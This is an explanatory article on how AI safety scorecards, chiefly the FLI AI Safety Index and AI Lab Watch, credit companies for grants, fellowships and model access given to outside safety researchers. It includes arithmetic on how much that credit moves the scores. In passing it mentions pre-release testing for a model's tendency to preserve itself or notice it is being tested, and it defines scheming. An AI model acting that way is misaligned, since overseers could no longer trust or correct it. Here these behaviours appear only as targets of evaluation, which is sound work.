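# How AI lab scorecards credit developers' support for outside safety research

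## What do AI lab scorecards rate, and what counts as outside safety research?

An AI lab scorecard is a published rating that compares how AI companies deal with the dangers of the systems they build. Nonprofits, university groups and individual researchers produce scorecards by reading what each company has published, sometimes sending it a questionnaire, and turning the findings into grades or percentages. They mostly rate what happens inside the company, such as whether staff test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release or whether employees can safely report a problem. Some raters also credit a company for helping safety researchers it does not employ. These outside researchers work at universities, at nonprofits or independently, and study how AI systems fail or do harm and how to prevent it. They often lack the money or the access to models that their experiments need.

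### Who publishes the ratings, and for whom

One such rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. The first edition, released in December 2024, graded six companies (Hardin, 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). The fourth edition, released in July 2026, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, each a single practice, such as marking AI-generated output, and grade the companies from A+ to F in six broad domains. Support for outside safety research is one of the 37 indicators. In early December 2026, the July edition was the latest listed on the institute's home page.

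Zach Stein-Perlman produced another scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), by himself. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* explains that he started it without funding or affiliation, by listing what companies should do for safety and then checking what they did. He gives seven companies a percentage in each of seven categories. One category, "Boosting safety research", covers both the research a company publishes and the help it gives outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site in September 2025, so its scores are more than a year old.

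Other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve developers only on their written policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

The intended readers are mainly policymakers and the public. In a two-page summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, but that the threat to their reputation pushes them to prioritize safety if their practices are visible and comparable. Hardin reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, expected ratings to encourage competitors to copy good practice.

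It is harder to tell whether the companies respond. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies had answered it. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and answering a survey is a small step. In the same round, xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

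Axios also noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panellists share that concern. The grades therefore reflect the standards of people worried about catastrophic risk, though this doesn't make the grades wrong. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly. That complaint has some bearing on outside research, since anyone can study an open model.

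### What the raters can see

Most of the evidence is public. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute reviewed system cards (the reports that companies publish alongside new models), research papers, policy documents, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press reports, up to 3 June. In April they also e-mailed the companies a 35-question survey on matters that are rarely public, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outsiders test models. Five of the nine companies replied. The panellists then graded this evidence, using their own judgement about which indicators matter most.

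The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot check individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. A low grade may reflect bad practice or a lack of disclosure, and the graders often can't tell which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a much stricter approach, in which third parties verify a developer's safety claims using deep and secure access to non-public information. Neither the FLI panel nor Stein-Perlman has that kind of access.

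Raters also use judgement when they turn evidence into a number. Stein-Perlman writes on AI Lab Watch that his scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorses the words more than the numbers. When he announced a rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Someone who had helped design the site gave a more modest defence of the numbers, saying that visitors can use them to see where the companies differ most, and so which parts of the long text are worth reading.

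### The forms of help

Outside safety research, then, is safety research by people whom the AI company does not employ. A company can help them in several ways.

A grant is money for a piece of research. The company may choose the recipients itself or pay into a fund that someone else runs. For example, OpenAI has contributed to the Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up. The fund supports independent research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

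A fellowship supports a person for a fixed period. Members of the Anthropic Fellows Program get four months of funding and a mentor from the company, and they work on questions such as how to supervise systems that are hard for people to check, or how to read what goes on inside a neural network. Companies also contribute their employees' time to mentoring outside their own fellowships. At MATS, an independent training programme, established researchers supervise newcomers to the field, and many of those mentors work for AI companies.

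An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's own software send requests to a model, and the company normally charges for each use. API credits waive the charge up to a set value, usually about $1,000 at Anthropic. The standard usage policies still apply under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Credits help researchers who are short of money but do little for those who need something the company doesn't sell.

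Deep model access meets that other need. The Future of Life Institute's examples include early access to unreleased models, versions without safety measures, the right to fine-tune a company's most advanced systems (train them further on one's own data), an allocation of computing power, and the permissions an employee would have. Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research* adds some more technical items, including the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. It also lists "helpful-only" models, which the developer has trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. If a model keeps refusing, researchers can learn little about what it could do if misused.

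Outsiders can do quite a lot without this support, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. For example, they can attack a publicly available system to see how it fails. But the agency wrote that evaluators will often need to collaborate with the developer to fully establish that a system is trustworthy. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, give everyone a good part of this access at once.

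A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In ordinary software the flaws are security holes; for AI models they include ways to make the model behave unsafely. The Future of Life Institute lists bounties with outside testing of models, in a different domain from grants and fellowships. It is debatable whether bounties support research or only pay for fault reports.

Stein-Perlman also counts it as help to outsiders when a company publishes its own safety research or releases the tools behind it. Google DeepMind, for example, released a set of tools for examining the internals of its open model Gemma. Outsiders benefit from this work, but it is not outside safety research because company staff did it. A rater who puts company and outside research under one heading can give a company a good score mainly for its own employees' work.

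### Three relations between a company and an outsider

Raters and companies use the word "external" for people who stand in quite different relations to the company.

Research best fits the idea of outside research when a company supports it without directing it. A university group, for example, gets a grant or some credits, picks its own question and method, and publishes what it finds. The company still has some influence because it decides whom to help, but the researchers control the work once they have the support. Anthropic, for instance, offers credits for work on safety topics it considers high priority.

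Testing that a company commissions is different, because the company wants to learn something about its own product. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of a model and looked for signs of misalignment, such as a tendency to preserve itself or awareness that it was being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also received a snapshot before release. Both organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that its staff could reproduce them and compare them with their own. A company can commission a test without paying for it, and a government institute is not its contractor. Still, the company decides who gets the model, which version they get and for how long, and the subject of the study is settled in advance.

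Some outsiders work inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the separate organisation Redwood Research, received employee-level access at Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute listed this in 2025 as Anthropic's deep model access for safety researchers. This is about as deep as access gets, but it went to one named person and nobody else could apply for it. Company fellows are somewhere between outsiders and staff. They aren't ordinary employees, but they work under a company mentor on subjects the company has chosen.

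Raters do not always separate commissioned testing from outside research. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence on support for outside research includes an entry on deep model access for each company. According to Anthropic's entry, the company reserves deeper access for a very limited number of partners who test models before release. OpenAI's entry covers third-party assessments, and Meta's covers evaluators who saw versions of its Muse Spark model early. All of this is commissioned testing, or close to it. The Index has a separate indicator for testing before release, so the same arrangement can count in a company's favor twice, once as product testing and once as support for outside research.

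### Why raters look at programmes at all

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders can hardly compare them on this obvious measure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a figure of £1.3 billion for Google DeepMind in 2024, but that covers the whole organisation, with no separate figure for safety, and it leaves out most of the real spending, such as the computing power behind the Gemini models. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they seldom disclose it, so it based its security indicators on practices for which evidence exists.

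Counting publications is one way around the problem. Stein-Perlman compiled a list of the companies' safety publications up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies. From 2023 onward, the extended list has 46 items for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI. Finke tried something similar with the companies' research posts in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* and acknowledged that the method's main fault is that it counts every output equally, though an output means something quite different from one company to the next. He suggested weighting by the number of authors, which would measure effort better but would still miss whatever a company never publishes.

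Outsiders can learn more about a company's grants and fellowships than about the pay or computing budget of its in-house safety team, because the company has to announce a programme to attract applicants. It has to say who is eligible and usually says what the programme is worth, so a rater gets a date, a link and often a sum of money.

The Future of Life Institute says it includes the indicator because outside researchers lack money and access, and a company that cares about safety across the whole field should supply them. It doesn't give visibility as a reason. Its argument may well be right, but when a company's budget is hidden, raters end up using the announced programme as a rough substitute, whether or not they intend to. This favours a company with a small, well-advertised scheme over one that spends heavily and says nothing. In 2025, the Institute entered "None found" under mentoring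 and funding for Meta and xAI. That entry reports the result of a search, which is weaker evidence than a set of financial accounts.

It is not obvious how to interpret the credit a company earns for supporting outside safety research. One issue is whether this support should count as safety investment, on a par with what the company spends on its own safety staff and computers. A salaried researcher and $1,000 of API credits are hard to compare, and the $1,000 is a retail price, which may be well above what the computing costs the company. Another issue is how independent the work must be. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to the outsiders who evaluate their models. Its definition of support for outside research includes no test of independence, though a fellow with a company mentor and a company topic is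 surely less independent than a professor whose grant comes from a government-run fund.

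## How does the FLI AI Safety Index give credit for outside research?

The FLI Index counts a company's support for outside research, such as grants or mentors, toward its letter grade in a broader domain called Existential Safety. This domain covers how well the company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence of the support under an indicator called "Supporting External Safety Research", and its reviewers weigh that evidence alongside several other things when they grade the domain. They give no separate mark for the support. The institute publishes enough about its method to show how much the support could count toward the grade, but not how much it counted for any one company.

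The July 2026 edition is the latest that the Future of Life Institute lists. The next may come out soon, since the institute publishes the Index twice a year and released its last winter edition in December 2025.

### The indicator

The Existential Safety domain has separate indicators for a company's support for outside safety research and for the technical safety research it has published itself. The other two indicators cover the company's published strategy for catastrophic risk and its arrangements for monitoring and controlling models that its own staff use.

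The Future of Life Institute defines the indicator as the extent to which companies "invest in and support external AI safety research", and it looks for three kinds of evidence:

- **Mentorship.** The company takes part in formal programmes such as MATS, supplies a certain number of mentors, or runs a fellowship of its own.
- **Funding.** The company gives grants, or lets safety researchers use its API free or at a reduced price.
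- **Deep model access.** The company gives researchers more than its public API offers, for example unreleased models or the permissions of an employee.

The definition is loose. The institute writes that evidence "may include" these things, so other evidence can count, and it sets no minimum for any of them. It also doesn't explain how to weigh them against each other, so a reviewer has no guidance on comparing a company that lends ten mentors with one that gives a million dollars. The number of mentors is one of the few countable things in the definition, but the 2026 entries name the MATS groups that company staff lead and don't give the number of mentors.

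The institute's overview of indicators has a shorter definition, which describes the supported safety work as "independent" where the longer one uses "external". The institute seems to use the two adjectives interchangeably. The shorter definition also adds collaboration with outside researchers as a form of support.

The institute argues for including the indicator because outside researchers are short of money and access. It adds that they need access to study what a model can really do, whether it is aligned, and how it works inside. Free computing and API credits make it possible for academics and independent researchers to run experiments on the most advanced models. These reasons all concern the benefit to the field. For the neighbouring indicator on published research, the institute also considers what the work shows about the company, and treats a company's own safety research as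 a meaningful investment in understanding the risks.

### Meta's entry

The evidence for each company takes up a few lines. In July 2026 the whole of Meta's entry, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it, came to this:

| Kind of evidence | Entry for Meta |
|---|---|
| Mentorship | The institute found no formal programme |
| Funding | The institute found no dedicated grants |
| Deep model access | Outside testers could use several versions of Muse Spark before its launch |

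A Meta researcher supervising a student on a safety topic would not count as a "formal" or "dedicated" programme, and neither would a general academic grant from Meta that happens to pay for safety work.

The line on access comes from Meta's own safety report on Muse Spark, its flagship model. The Future of Life Institute describes the same testers more fully in the Risk Assessment domain, under testing before release. They include Apollo Research, SecureBio, Scale AI and several other organisations, which examined areas such as resistance to harmful requests, cybersecurity and biological risk. The entry lists no access that, for example, a university group could use to study a question of its own.

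Under the definition, a strict reviewer could therefore decide that Meta gives outside research no support. A more generous one could give Meta some credit because the institute's list of examples includes early access to model variants.

Meta is fairly typical. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have positive entries under mentorship or funding. The other six companies, including Meta, have the same two negative lines. Four of the six (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) get an entry under deep access because they publish model weights. xAI has no positive entries under any heading.

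### What changed since July 2025

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute presented the evidence in two tables. One covered deep model access, with a short entry for each of the seven companies it then rated. The other covered mentoring and funding together, and for four of the companies it said only "None found". In 2026 the institute used the same three headings in the same order for every company, which makes gaps easier to see and companies easier to compare.

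The evidence also became more current. The 2025 sheet listed a $10 million round of grants from OpenAI in 2023 and a one-off call from Anthropic in July 2024 for outsiders to develop model evaluations. The institute left both out in 2026. But only the 2025 sheet roughly indicated how many MATS mentors companies provided, with "a high number" from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI.

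In 2025, Meta's only credit was for open weights, since anyone could download its most advanced models. By 2026, its flagship was Muse Spark, whose weights it has not released, and the only evidence in its favour was the testers.

This doesn't mean that Meta withdrew what it had released. In another domain of the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta earlier published the weights of its Llama models, and that xAI did the same for an old model, Grok-1. In 2025 the institute had listed Grok-1 as xAI's deep access for researchers, while explaining that it was not a frontier model. In 2026 it wrote that it could identify no deep access at xAI, although Grok-1 was still available. The likelier explanation is that the institute stopped counting an outdated model, but a reader who compares the two sheets would think that xAI had stopped helping researchers.

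### How the reviewers arrive at a letter

On 3 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent its seven reviewers the evidence and the companies' survey answers. The grading sheet for each domain ends with one box per company. For Existential Safety, for example, a reviewer reads Meta's entries under all four indicators and then gives Meta a single letter grade, with a plus or minus if needed. The sheet has no boxes for individual indicators, so reviewers don't have to decide what Meta's support for outside research is worth by itself.

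The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, and reviewers can choose whether to explain how they weighted them. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel. The freedom has a good justification, since a fixed formula would count a company's mentoring as much as its strategy for avoiding catastrophe. But it also allows two reviewers to give Meta the same grade for different reasons, or different grades on the same evidence.

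Reviewers can also see the same item twice. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project appears in its entry on outside research, as help for outsiders, and again in its entry on existential safety strategy, as part of its plan for controlling advanced AI. The repetition doesn't automatically add points, because the domain gets only one grade.

The institute then averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score for the domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain, and it keeps individual grades confidential. A reviewer who raised a company's Existential Safety grade by a full letter would add about 0.14 to its domain score and 0.02 to its overall score if all seven reviewers graded that domain, or about 0.33 and 0.06 if only three did.

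To average letter grades, the institute converts them to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute evidently rounds down to the nearest grade when it converts averages back to letters, since xAI got an F for an overall score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to zero.

The grade cut-offs explain an apparent decline at OpenAI. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave the company a score of 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In July 2026 its score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28, which lowered its grade to a C. One sentence in the full report mistakenly pairs the 2.28 with a C+, but the summary table and Axios's coverage both list a C.

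Rounding down also hides differences in score within each domain. Meta's six domain grades in July 2026 were D+, D-, C-, F, D+ and D+. Converted to numbers, they average 1.05, but the Future of Life Institute gives Meta an overall score of 1.32. The difference of 0.27 comes from fractions that the letters don't show. An F in Existential Safety can stand for any average from zero to just under 0.7. If Meta set up a grant programme and the reviewers raised its average in that domain from 0.2 to 0.6, the published grade would still be an F, but the overall score would rise by 0.07.

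### What one indicator is worth

Reviewers choose their own weights, so support for outside research has no official share of the total score. Each of the six domains makes up one sixth of the overall score, and support for outside research is one of four indicators in its domain. If reviewers weight the indicators within a domain equally, its share is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24, or about 4.2%.

The same calculation for all six domains gives quite uneven results, because the domains count equally but contain between four and ten indicators:

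| Domain | Indicators | Share of total per indicator | Points gained by going from F to A on one indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 (2.8%) | 0.11 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 (1.9%) | 0.07 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| **Existential Safety** | **4** | **1/24 (4.2%)** | **0.17** |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 (1.7%) | 0.07 |

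By this measure, support for outside research has two and a half times the weight of an indicator in Information Sharing, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. It has the same weight as the company's own published safety research. It also has the same weight as the company's strategy for existential safety, though few people would defend weighting those two equally. These ratios follow from how the Future of Life Institute grouped its indicators, and nothing suggests that it chose them on purpose. The institute used 33 indicators in July 2025 and has added more since, but Existential Safety had the same four then, so the nominal share for outside research hasn't changed.

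Three other indicators concern outsiders who examine a company's models: bug bounties, testing before release, and independent review of the company's own safety evaluations. All three belong to Risk Assessment, so each would count for 1/36 of the total. A grant programme has one and a half times the nominal weight of a bug bounty. The four indicators that involve outsiders together make up one eighth of the total.

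Each letter grade on support for outside research is worth 1/24 of a point, or about 0.04, so a company that went from an F to an A would gain 4 × 1/24, or about 0.17. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 in July 2026 (2.66 to 2.28), so even that gain would not have let OpenAI catch up. Both companies already run fellowships, mentoring or grant schemes of some kind, and the realistic difference between them on this indicator is far smaller than four letters.

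Small gains on this indicator can still change an overall grade near a cut-off. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+ overall, and under equal weights it would have reached one by improving about half a letter on this indicator. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- and needed to improve about a full letter. xAI has no recorded support for outside research. If it gets a zero here, raising that to a D+ would add about 0.05 points, roughly what it needed to pass overall. A modest programme for outside researchers might therefore have spared xAI one of the three failing grades that the institute listed among its key findings.

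Equal weights are only an assumption, however. A general version of the sum is:

change in overall score = (change on the indicator × its weight within the domain) ÷ 6

Support for outside research counts for nothing in the total score if reviewers ignore it, and for one sixth if they grade its domain on nothing else. Its actual share is somewhere in that range and probably differs from reviewer to reviewer. At one sixth, a rise from F to A on this indicator would add 0.67 points to the total. For a rise from F to A to match Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, reviewers would have to give the indicator 57% of the weight in its domain, which seems unlikely for one indicator of four.

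The credit Anthropic got for helping outside researchers also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about weights. Anthropic's grade in Existential Safety was a D+, which means an average below 1.7, so the whole domain contributed less than 0.29 to its overall score of 2.66. Help for outside researchers was only one part of that domain, so it cannot have added more than that.

### A scale about strategy

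To keep reviewers consistent, the institute describes for them what each letter grade means in each domain. The scale for Existential Safety is about strategy at every level, while the scale for Risk Assessment includes the role of outsiders at four of its five levels.

| Grade | Existential Safety | Role of outsiders in Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive strategy based on evidence, with quantitative safeguards and research plans | Strong independent review |
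| B | Strong strategy with clear aims for alignment and a promising technical route | Limited external review |
| C | Basic strategy, with general preparedness and a research focus but few measurable safeguards | Little external input |
| D | Weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans and minimal technical rigour | No external review |
| F | No credible strategy; safeguards missing, or catastrophic risk increased | Not specified |

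No level of the Existential Safety scale mentions mentoring, funding or access for researchers. The nearest terms are "research plans" and "research focus", which describe a company's own research at least as well as its grants to outside researchers. If reviewers applied the scale literally, a company that gave $100 million to outside safety research but had no strategy would get an F. Reviewers therefore have to use their own discretion to give any credit for outside research in this domain.

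Reviewers appear to have used that discretion. In the July 2026 results, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The Future of Life Institute writes that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", and that they scored higher only because they had more substantial research records and supported external researchers.

The grades fit that account, since the three companies that passed are the only three with entries under mentorship and funding. But they also have by far the most safety publications. The institute counted publications since 2023 and found at least 28 for each of the three, nine for Meta, four for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four companies. Because the same three companies lead on both research and help for outsiders, readers can't tell from the grades which of the two impressed the reviewers.

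There is some reason to doubt the "only". The statement is the institute's summary of several reviewers' opinions, and readers can't check it because the grades are confidential. Elsewhere in the report, the institute lists the constructive efforts it saw in this domain, and help for outside researchers is not among them. The list consists of Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, OpenAI's call for institutions to govern AI, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, and Meta's provisions on loss of control. The institute also doesn't recommend that any of the nine companies provide mentors, grants or better access for researchers.

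Earlier editions provide a further test, since the same four indicators made up the domain each time. These are the Existential Safety grades from July 2025, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and from July 2026:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D | D |
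| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | F | F |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | F |

OpenAI's F in July 2025 suggests that research and outside support are not enough to lift a company above the bottom grade. Its entry already included API credits for researchers, a MATS mentor and the $10 million in grants. Google DeepMind's entry had mentors but no funding, and the company got a D-. The gap between their scores may have been tiny, since an F covers a wide range of scores. Reviewers may also have marked OpenAI down for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute was then urging it to rebuild the safety staff it had lost.

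The panel also changed, with only four of the six reviewers from July 2025 still among its seven members a year later. OpenAI's rise from an F to a D+ could reflect better work at the company, its new contribution to the Alignment Project, or reviewers who place more value on such contributions.

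## How do other ratings treat the same help?

Raters differ widely in how much credit they give for supporting outside research and in what a company must do to earn it. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman puts help for outsiders in the same category as a company's own research, and in July 2025 that category made up about a third of the leading companies' scores. A Stanford-led transparency rating gives points for disclosure, so a company can earn them by disclosing that it gives no help. Two ratings of companies' promises barely cover such support.

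### A category shared with the company's own research

"Boosting safety research" made up 14% of the overall score on AI Lab Watch. Of the seven categories, only risk assessment (27%) and preventing scheming (21%) counted for more. Scheming is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures. Stein-Perlman based the weights on how much each category currently matters for safety and how informative the evidence in it is.

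To score well, a company had to publish extreme-risk research that other companies could use, and give outsiders deep model access and mentoring. The site's short description of the category doesn't mention money. Stein-Perlman's earlier post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, listed API credits as a form of help but mentioned grants only in a footnote about an unspecified sum that companies had paid towards grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

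The overall score is a weighted average, so a company's points from the category are its category score times 0.14. Anthropic's 68%, for example, gave it 9.5 points out of 14. The table shows this calculation for all seven companies. The totals are based on the site's rounded category scores and can differ slightly from the whole percentages it published.

| Company | Score in the category | Points from the category | Overall score | Points from the other six categories |
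|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 9.5 | 27.5 | 18.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 56% | 7.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| OpenAI | 37% | 5.2 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| Meta | 28% | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| xAI | 0% | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 15% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The category made up 35% of Anthropic's score, 37% of Google DeepMind's and 30% of OpenAI's. These shares are more than twice the official weight because the companies scored so much lower in the other categories. On average, the seven companies scored 30% in this category, 15% in both risk assessment and sharing information about risks, and 6% or less in each of the other four.

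Meta relies most on this category, which provides about 85% of its score. It got 1% for risk assessment, 2% for preventing scheming and nothing in the remaining four. Without the category, Meta would drop from fourth place to well behind xAI and roughly level with Microsoft. Google DeepMind would stay ahead of OpenAI, but its lead would shrink from 3.6 points to 1.

The FLI Index has the opposite effect. It also groups a company's own research with its help for outsiders, but in a domain where no company got more than a D+ in July 2026. That domain supplied less than 11% of Anthropic's overall score. On AI Lab Watch, a good record on research supplied at least three times as large a share of Anthropic's score, though the comparison is rough because the two ratings are a year apart.

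A company's headline percentage combines criteria that Stein-Perlman weighted separately within each category, so it doesn't show how much of the 14% rewarded help for outsiders. Judging by some of the scores, published research seems to have counted for a lot.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), anyone could download Meta's and DeepSeek's best models in July 2025, and the institute found no mentoring or funding at either company. Their recorded help for outsiders was therefore about the same, but Meta scored 28% in Stein-Perlman's category and DeepSeek scored 8%. The 20-point gap most likely comes from Meta's own publications, since the institute later counted nine safety publications by Meta since 2023 and none by DeepSeek. If so, at least 2.8 of Meta's 3.9 points came from work by its own staff.

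Microsoft's score fits the same explanation. In *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Stein-Perlman wrote that Microsoft had done nothing for outside researchers, apart from any safety research it had published. Microsoft still got 15% in the 2025 scorecard. It may have started helping outsiders by then, but its publications could account for the whole score.

xAI got 0% despite Grok-1, the old open model that the Future of Life Institute still listed as deep access in 2025. The two raters seem to have disagreed about whether an outdated open model was worth anything to safety researchers.

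How much outside help could change the total depends on its share of the category's weight. If it had half, a company that went from no help to full marks would gain 7 points, slightly more than Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind. If it had a quarter, the company would gain 3.5 points, which would have been enough to lift xAI past Meta. Outside help has a nominal share of 4.2% in the FLI Index, so it probably had more weight on AI Lab Watch unless it made up less than about a third of the category.

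A promise of help was not enough to earn credit, because Stein-Perlman scored public information about what companies were doing and kept a separate page on their commitments. He had doubts about his figures, and when he announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why it had so many numbers given those doubts. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. That defence seems fair for large gaps, such as 68% against 8%, but weaker for small ones. Google DeepMind's one-point lead over OpenAI in the other six categories could easily vanish with different weights.

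### Points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It has 100 indicators worth one point each. Its third edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, which scored 41 on average, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). IBM, which neither the FLI Index nor AI Lab Watch covers, came first with 95 points.

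Seven of the indicators concern outsiders who use, test or report problems with a company's models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the rules for each and the points that Meta received for its Llama 4 models:

| Indicator | What the company must disclose | Does disclosing that it has none earn the point? | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Where to apply for API credits, who qualifies and how soon applicants hear back | Yes | 1 |
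| Specialized access | Whether anyone gets early, subsidized or deeper access, and how many users of each kind do | Apparently | 0 |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Which outsiders tested the model, on what terms and for what payment | Yes | 0 |
| External risk evaluation | How many contractors of each kind evaluated risks | Yes | 0 |
| AI bug bounty | Which flaws qualify, how to report them and what the rewards are | Yes | 1 |
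| Responsible disclosure policy | How to report a flaw and what happens next | Yes | 1 |
| Safe harbor | Its policy on suing outsiders who test its models in good faith | Yes | 0 |

The two indicators closest to support for outside research, researcher credits and specialized access, together make up 2% of the total. All seven indicators make up 7%.

The third column shows that this rating scores how clearly a company discloses its help for outsiders, rather than how much it gives. A company that gave outsiders no credits, special access, bounty or legal protection could get all seven points by saying so clearly. Meta got three, although it runs a bug bounty that covers its AI and lets anyone download Llama 4.

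Meta got a point for researcher credits after telling the graders that researchers could download Llama and so had no need to request credits. The graders treated this as a disclosure that Meta doesn't grant credits. For specialized access, Meta replied that developers could have the model weights if they accepted its licence. It got no point for this because it didn't say who, if anyone, received special access.

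A transparency rating is supposed to reward candour, so this isn't a flaw, but it means the points don't measure generosity. A company could give credits to hundreds of safety researchers and still score zero on that indicator if it never published its selection criteria.

The details the graders require can still help outside researchers. An applicant for credits learns where to apply, what the company is looking for and when to expect an answer. In the model answer for specialized access, an imaginary company reports that it gave early access to 250 academics and two government bodies, and to nobody in industry or at nonprofits. If real companies published such figures, other raters could compare the size of the companies' programmes instead of just noting that they exist.

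The rules for testing before release go further, requiring the company to disclose who controls the results, including any conditions on publishing them, and any payments between the company and its testers. In the model answer, the testing organisation METR decides whether to publish its findings but must let the company review them first, and neither pays the other. A company that names all its testers can also get the point by disclosing only the terms not covered by a confidentiality agreement.

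Few companies seem to meet this standard. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that only some companies let third parties evaluate their models before release, and that companies often gave little insight into how they ran their evaluations. In their table comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI earned the point and Anthropic did not on two indicators, one of which was for bug bounties. Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI on the other six.

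Anthropic may have had a bug bounty even though it didn't get the point for one. The graders award that point for public documentation of the programme's scope, reporting process and rewards, or for a statement that there isn't one. Anthropic also didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered the evidence themselves, as they did for five other companies. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the graders scored considerably higher. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. A missing point may therefore reflect a company's unwillingness to answer questions as much as its support for researchers.

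### Promises kept and promises written down

In 2025, researchers scored 16 AI companies on whether they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. One of these was to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in the companies' systems. Companies earned no credit for a promise alone, because all of them had already made one.

EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that 16 companies averaged 34.4% on the commitment about third-party reporting of flaws. OpenAI got full marks, and half of the companies got zero. The other half therefore averaged about 69%, so the low overall average mostly reflects companies that had done nothing the graders could credit.

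The average for sharing safety research was much higher, at 71%. Several companies got full marks and only two got zero. Companies averaged 62% for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and three got zero.

The difference between 71% and 34.4% suggests that companies find it easier to publish their own work than to invite outsiders to look for faults. A company can choose what to publish and when, but if it runs a reporting scheme it has to deal with whatever outsiders find. The graders may also have judged research sharing more leniently, in which case the averages would overstate how much easier publishing is.

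Neither score measures whether a company supports outside research with grants, mentors or deep access. A reporting scheme lets outsiders tell the company about a flaw, perhaps for a reward, but it doesn't fund a study or give anyone a better version of the model. Research sharing, judging by its name, covers what the company itself shares. A company could therefore do well on both without giving outside researchers any such support.

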